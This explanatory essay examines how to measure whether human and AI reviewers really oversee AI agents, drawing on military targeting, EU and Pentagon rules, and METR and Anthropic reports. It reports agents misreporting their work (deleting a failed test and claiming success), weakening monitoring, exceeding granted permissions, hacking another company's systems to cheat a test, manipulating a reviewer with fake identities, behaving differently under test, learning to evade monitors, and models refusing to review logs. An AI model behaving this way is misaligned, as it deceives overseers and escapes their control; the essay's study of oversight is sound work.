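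Time per item is most useful for identifying reviews that were too short to be real. If opening and reading the relevant file takes at least 40 seconds and most decisions took eight, reviewers made most of their decisions without reading the file. A long time is much weaker evidence, since a reviewer may leave an item open while doing something else. Teams with similar averages can also work very differently. A team that approves 90% of its items in five seconds and spends 20 minutes on each of the others averages just over two minutes, about the same as a team that spends two minutes on every item. The first team may be reviewing better, if the quick items really are easy. An outsider should therefore ask for the full distribution of times and a log of which files the reviewers opened.

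Asking reviewers to explain past decisions can show what they relied on. If an analyst's only reasons for approving a target are that the target scored high and was male, the machine made nearly all of the decision. But a good explanation is weaker evidence than it seems. For *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked volunteers to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph. Most did not notice, and many explained why they preferred the face they had rejected.

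An honest reviewer who handled 107 items one day last month may remember nothing about a particular one. A short note written at the time of the decision is better evidence of real review than the reviewer's memory, especially if it mentions something that appears only in the underlying file. Identical notes on hundreds of items suggest that someone pasted them.

Comparing the careful team with no review comes closest to measuring what review is for. Without review, all 1,070 flagged actions would have gone ahead, so the team's immediate effect was to stop 63 harmful actions and ten harmless ones. Some of these may still happen later, since the agent may find another command that does the same thing, or a rejected target may reappear on the next list if nobody corrects the database. An outsider should follow a sample of refusals for several weeks to see whether the actions stayed blocked.

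Counting refusals can also understate the benefit of review. Engineers may give agents narrower permissions because they know reviewers will look, which prevents harmful actions before they reach the review list. A randomised comparison like the Swedish breast screening trial would measure the total effect if a share of low-risk tasks ran without review, though an army could not reasonably do this with air strikes.

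Reviewers may adapt to any of these measures once their employer turns it into a target. If every review must last a minute, people will leave items open for a minute. Rechecking a random sample of approvals is the hardest of these tests to game, because reviewers do not know which approvals someone will recheck, so the most reliable way to do well is to make good decisions.

### What American and European rules demand

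The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons (Directive 3000.09) and the EU AI Act's provision on human oversight of high-risk AI systems (Article 14) both require human involvement without specifying how to measure it.

| | Directive 3000.09 | Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Issued in 2012, with a new version on 25 January 2023 | Adopted in 2024, with duties starting on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
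| Covers | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | High-risk civilian systems, such as many used in hiring and credit scoring |
| Main standard | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | People can effectively oversee the system while it is in use |
| Understanding | Trained operators can readily understand the controls | Overseers can interpret the output and know the system's limits |
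| Power to stop | Clear procedures for switching functions off | Overseers can disregard, override or reverse the output, and stop the system |
| Minimum time or maximum workload | None | None |

The Pentagon deliberately left "appropriate" flexible, because the right amount of judgement differs between, say, a missile defence system and a drone strike on a house. This flexibility is reasonable, but it makes the standard hard to test.

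The directive also relies heavily on who selects the target. A weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human involvement is autonomous, and in most cases senior officials must approve it before development and again before use. A weapon that attacks only targets an operator has selected is semi-autonomous and usually does not need these approvals. An operator who accepts a computer's suggestion after 20 seconds has still, on paper, selected the target, so nominal review could help a weapon avoid them. The directive covers weapons, so software that only recommends targets to people, such as the Maven Smart System, largely falls outside it.

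Article 14 more specifically requires that overseers be able to notice when the system behaves abnormally and to remain aware of automation bias. A related article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. This protects against error only if both people examine the evidence themselves instead of reading the same score.

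Article 14 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it. It will now apply to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, later than to most other high-risk systems. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, and an ordinary coding agent would not usually count as high-risk, so Article 14 would not protect many of the reviewers discussed here even after it applies.

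Mitchell and colleagues argue that frameworks like these list what overseers should be able to do but barely address whether they can realistically do it at each decision. An organisation could meet the requirement on paper by giving its reviewers a stop button, a training course and a notice about automation bias, and still ask them to judge 1,000 items a day. Regulators could make this harder by asking for the range of review times and the results of rechecking approvals.

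### An outside review of Anthropic's monitoring

Few outsiders have been able to examine how an AI company oversees its own agents. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risk from misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic rated the risk "low", up from "very low" in February, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). It based the rating partly on the argument that monitoring would probably limit the damage if a model misbehaved.

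On 20 October, the outside evaluator METR published its assessment of that argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. But they thought this was mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

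They had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. These led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone reading only the published report could not have known this.

The review itself had serious limits. Jurkovic and colleagues described it as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal report, so they could judge the company's account of its monitors but could not test them. Anthropic could also veto publication or redact any part. It redacted nothing, and METR changed some wording and clarified some points after the company's comments but did not change its conclusions. Publishing unwelcome findings under those terms shows some independence, although readers might not learn of a review that the company had blocked.

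In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's own model, Claude, also reviews the risk assessment. Such a review may catch gaps in the reasoning, but it is a poor substitute for external review, because a misaligned model might overlook or conceal the problems that matter most.

METR's reviews appear to have had some effect on Anthropic's actions. In May, METR (2026) judged that the February report's section on the risk from models automating AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then issued an updated review that anticipated changes to the public report. That summer, preparing for outside scrutiny also led Anthropic to discover the fourth cyber incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company then notified all the affected parties.

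Anthropic does not appear to have published a reply to the October review. Five days before the review came out, it had announced better access for future reviews. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company said that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic explained that it could not make all the relevant information public, and that it wanted evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it did.

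The next assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), looked at how much AI was speeding up the company's research, not at its monitoring. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table shows readers where evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of what that evidence shows.

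## Where AI agents differ from sensor data

AI agents are much easier to oversee than a battlefield in one respect, because an organisation can have them record what they do. A drone's camera shows only the place it is pointing at, and analysts have to infer the rest. An agent's log can hold every command it ran, every file it opened and every instruction it received, so a reviewer can go back to the step before a mistake. Engineers can also restore a copy of the system as it was at that step and run the agent again, though it may make a different choice.

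The records still have to be complete. In 2026 OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on a test. METR (2026) investigated the attack using more than a thousand transcripts, but its data was missing some of the agents' communication and activity.

Organisations can also slow their agents down and limit what they may do, which an army cannot do to its enemy. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after agents acted against real people in ways their task did not call for. It tightened the agents' internet access and began monitoring tests in real time, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By 1 October it could resume most of its testing.

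Narrower permissions also leave less to review. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which an AI reviewer approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case where someone asked Claude for read-only access to billing data and it tried to use a role with full administrative control. The reviewer blocked the attempt. If Claude had lacked permission to grant that role, no reviewer would have needed to catch it. But people tend to loosen limits that interrupt them. By June 2026, about half of command-line users of Claude Code had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules allowed almost any command.

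Test cases for AI agents are also cheaper. To test whether analysts can spot a hidden missile launcher, an army needs a launcher or a good decoy, and an aircraft to film it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a test that used 1,000 generated attempts to leak confidential data. An early version of the company's AI reviewer missed 5.7% of them, but 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. The real cases involved other kinds of harm, and with only 52 of them the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%, but the gap is still a reason not to rely on invented cases alone. Mitchell and colleagues add that thorough testing of long, multi-step tasks costs more than most organisations can afford.

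### Holding a deletion for a week

The biggest advantage is that many agent actions can be delayed or undone. Suppose the reviewer approves deleting the folder of customer records that the company's register wrongly listed as old test data, and the system moves the folder to a holding area for seven days before erasing it. The agent carries on working, and anyone who needs the folder during that week will find it missing while it can still be restored.

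If there is a 50% chance each day that somebody notices, the chance of someone noticing within a week is 99%. For an archive that people seldom open, the daily chance might be 5%, which gives only 30% over a week but 79% over 30 days. The main cost is storage. With 500 deletions a day averaging two gigabytes each, a 30-day hold takes up 30 terabytes, which most companies can afford.

The hold also lets reviewers leave a busy Monday's deletions until a quiet Thursday. They still have the same amount of work, so some holds may run out before anyone has checked the deletions.

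A commander can postpone a strike on a fixed building, and an extra day might have given someone enough time to recheck the school in Minab. Waiting to strike a mobile launcher may mean losing the target. In either case, discovering a mistake after the missile lands cannot save the people it kills, so every useful check has to come before launch. An AI agent's deletion, by contrast, can pass a careless check and still do no lasting harm if the data can be restored.

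Some agent actions, such as showing a customer list to a stranger, are more like the strike because they can't be undone. It is therefore sensible to base human approval on "what can be unwound versus what can't", as a security chief put it in TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep*. Anthropic applies much the same rule. Claude can edit files inside a project without a check because version control keeps the earlier copies. But the AI reviewer exists to block actions like Claude's attempt to delete branches (separate lines of work on the same code) on a shared server after a user vaguely asked for a clean-up of old ones.

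### When the agent also writes the report

An enemy can fool a camera with a decoy tank but does not write the analyst's report. An AI agent is harder to oversee because it describes its own work, and the description may be wrong in the agent's favour.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) looked for such cases in 8,600 real coding sessions. One agent removed a test that it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests. A language model following written criteria found that agents had severely oversold their work in this way in 1.8% of sessions from a public collection, and had seriously weakened monitoring or review without permission in 1.9%. The rates were 0.1% and zero in sessions from Transluce, the research organisation where Zhang works, so they clearly vary a great deal with the users, tasks or models.

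If the agents in the invented example take 50 actions per task, they complete 20,000 tasks a day. At the higher rate, 360 of those tasks would end with a seriously misleading report.

An agent can also try to influence the reviewer directly. TechTarget describes a UK AISI test in which an agent created fake online identities and used them in a failed attempt to persuade a person to approve malicious code.

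One defence is to withhold the agent's account from the reviewer. Anthropic shows its AI reviewer the user's messages and the agent's commands, but removes the agent's explanations and the results its tools return. When engineers put these back, the reviewer did worse on the real cases. Without them, however, the reviewer cannot always determine where a detail came from. For example, if the agent cancels a job the user never named, the reviewer cannot determine whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up.

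Agents may also act differently when there are signs that someone is testing them, which is partly why Zhang used ordinary sessions. An agent that behaves well in every test it recognises will look safer than it is. Military targets also change their behaviour when they expect to be watched. India prepared its 1998 nuclear tests largely at night, and put equipment back in its usual place before American satellites passed over. The difference is partly one of degree, but *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for UK AISI, reports that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

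### Training an agent to satisfy its monitor

Developers could use a monitor's warnings in training by rewarding an agent whenever the monitor flags nothing. The agent can earn that reward by behaving well or by doing harm in ways the monitor doesn't detect. Suppose an agent takes 100 harmful actions and the monitor detects 90 of them. Training then eliminates 45 of those 90 and turns the other 45 into forms the monitor misses.

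| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions the monitor recognises and stops | 90 | 0 |
| Harmful actions that go ahead | 10 | 55 |
| All harmful actions | 100 | 55 |

The agent attempts less harm than before, but more than five times as much gets through, and the organisation no longer receives any warnings. These numbers are invented, and training might eliminate nearly all of the 90. Only an audit of the actions that the monitor passed would show which had happened.

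Enemies also adapt to surveillance, but they have to guess what the sensors missed because no army tells them after every attempt. Adding more AI monitors gives only partial protection. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that averaging several AI judges reduces the errors that differ between them but not the errors they all make. Brodsky's *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring an agent's written reasoning can also fail when that reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. It therefore seems wise to keep at least one check out of training.

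### Work that is hard to judge

A trained analyst can usually tell whether a picture shows a truck, but someone reviewing an agent's 2,000-line change to a payment system may read all of it and still not know whether it is correct. Kerner (2026) reports in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* that only 26% of the 377 engineers and engineering leaders in a LeadDev survey were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey.

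This makes oversight harder for some kinds of work than for others. Reid and colleagues point out that software is unusually easy to check, because programs can test it and errors surface quickly. Checking legal work requires a qualified practitioner's judgement, and a long-term plan has no correct answer to compare it with. Drone analysts also face difficult cases, such as deciding whether a man is burying a bomb or clearing a ditch, but more of their work involves things a trained person can recognise.

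A series of steps may also be harmful even if each step is harmless on its own. An agent might open a customer list, compress it to save space and upload a file to a sharing site. The filter in the example checks each action separately and could pass all three. Checking every pair of actions would be impractical, since a task with 50 actions has 1,225 pairs. Somebody has to follow the whole task. At ten minutes each, reviewing 20,000 tasks a day would take 3,333 hours, or 556 reviewers.

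Military analysts also piece together sequences, such as a parked car, a man digging and a wire across the road. But harm from AI agents can be spread across several agents. Reid and colleagues describe failures that arise from how agents interact, when no single agent has malfunctioned. For example, one agent might export customer names for an internal report, and another might publish the report because its instructions say that reports are public.

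### The case for AI reviewers

No organisation is likely to hire 556 people to read its agents' work, and the number would grow with every agent it added. Semafor reported that the transcripts from the Hugging Face attack contained about as much text as 10,000 novels. At a novel a day, one person would need about 40 working years to read them. METR had six days on site, so it used AI to analyse the transcripts, using about $400,000 in computing credits supplied by OpenAI. Only another AI system can read this fast. In the LeadDev survey, 47% said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code those same agents had written. Central Command similarly uses Maven to look for inconsistencies in target records.

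AI reviewers may also be more attentive than people. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to work with a coding agent and, partway through each session, replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. It also gave these commands to its AI reviewer. Anthropic's published totals imply the following results.

| | AI reviewer blocked it | AI reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
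| Person blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The AI reviewer blocked 89% of the commands, and the testers blocked 13.6%. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the AI reviewer did not get worse.

The testers added almost nothing to the AI reviewer's result. Together, the testers and the AI reviewer would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the AI reviewer's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that it allowed. They caught only six, probably because some commands looked harmless to both.

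Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose. They also approved requests in the middle of other work, so the experiment shows little about a trained reviewer who has two minutes for each item. Anthropic has written that auto mode may be a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action.

Weaker evidence from real use supports the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and an AI model graded the harm.

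In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested several models on agent logs that METR's staff had labelled by hand. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best models caught nearly all cases of agents cheating on a task and about 80% of cases in which an agent hid its abilities. Two other models, both from Anthropic, refused to review the logs. In the example, a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 1,000 harmless tasks a day. Checking them at ten minutes each would take 167 hours, but the reviewers have only 60. Hall and Thompson conclude that such auditors are very useful for estimating how common a problem is, but not yet for catching nearly every case.

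### Where AI reviewers make the same mistakes

METR warned that its AI analysts were "often-unreliable". They sometimes sided with the agents they were investigating. Semafor reported that in one case an analysis agent failed to say clearly that an attacker's use of stolen credentials was malicious. A second AI analyst checked that work and suggested that the first might have overstated the concern. METR had used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to examine OpenAI's agents, so the reviewer may have shared some of their tendencies.

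Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much AI judges' errors overlap. The judges had to pick the better of two answers. The researchers then estimated how many judges with unrelated errors would provide as much information as the actual group:

effective number of judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Ten judges built from smaller models had an r of 0.21, so they were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

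Better models still made correlated errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. A majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time if their errors had been unrelated, but it was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than one model alone.

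An earlier study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), also found more overlap in errors among accurate models, and among models from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues found about as much overlap between leading models from different companies as within one company's range, so a reviewer from another supplier may be less independent than it looks. Using a different type of system may not help much either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a model built specifically for such decisions. None of these studies tested judges on harmful agent actions, where the overlap could be larger or smaller.

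Giving the reviewer better evidence may improve oversight more than adding another reviewer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) describes an AI judge that flagged a bad answer once it could also see the three passages the answer was supposed to be based on. For an agent's work, the evidence would include the files the agent changed.

Shared errors are a serious objection to letting AI reviewers make the final decision, but only a weak objection to using them. An AI reviewer that misses 17% of harmful actions still catches far more than ten people who are given 5.6 times as much material as they can read.

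### Work that would remain for people

People would still set the rules for what each agent may touch, which actions must wait, and when to shut an agent down. They would also approve irreversible actions. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and the law requires a person to give some approvals, such as signing off an audit.

Reviewing an agent's actions also involves deciding what the user agreed to. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, its AI reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. A human reviewer can ask the user what they meant. People may also do better with a few large decisions than with many small ones. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they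 see but only 3% of individual requests, although many of those rejections may be about taste rather than safety.

Specialists would have to judge the work that AI reviewers handle badly. In *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) arranged AI reviewers in layers to check medical cases, and the system beat the alternatives on four of five safety tests. In a separate study, its accuracy at deciding how urgently patients needed care rose from 40% to 60% when clinicians gave it feedback. Newer models would probably start above 40%.

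People also have to check the AI reviewers. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with trustworthy labels, which can show how accurate the reviewers are and which errors they share.

The ten reviewers in the example could manage much of this. Suppose an AI reviewer reads all 10,089 items flagged at the looser setting and misses 17% of the harmful ones, as Anthropic's did. It would send people 75 of the 90 harmful ones. Anthropic's false-alarm rate was 0.4% on ordinary actions, but flagged actions look more suspicious, so assume 5% here. People would receive about 575 items a day, which would take 19 hours to review at two minutes each. In another 33 hours a day, they could check 1,000 of the roughly 9,500 items the AI reviewer cleared, and would find about three harmful actions every two days. A sample of the same size from everything the filter left out would turn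 up one every 99 days.
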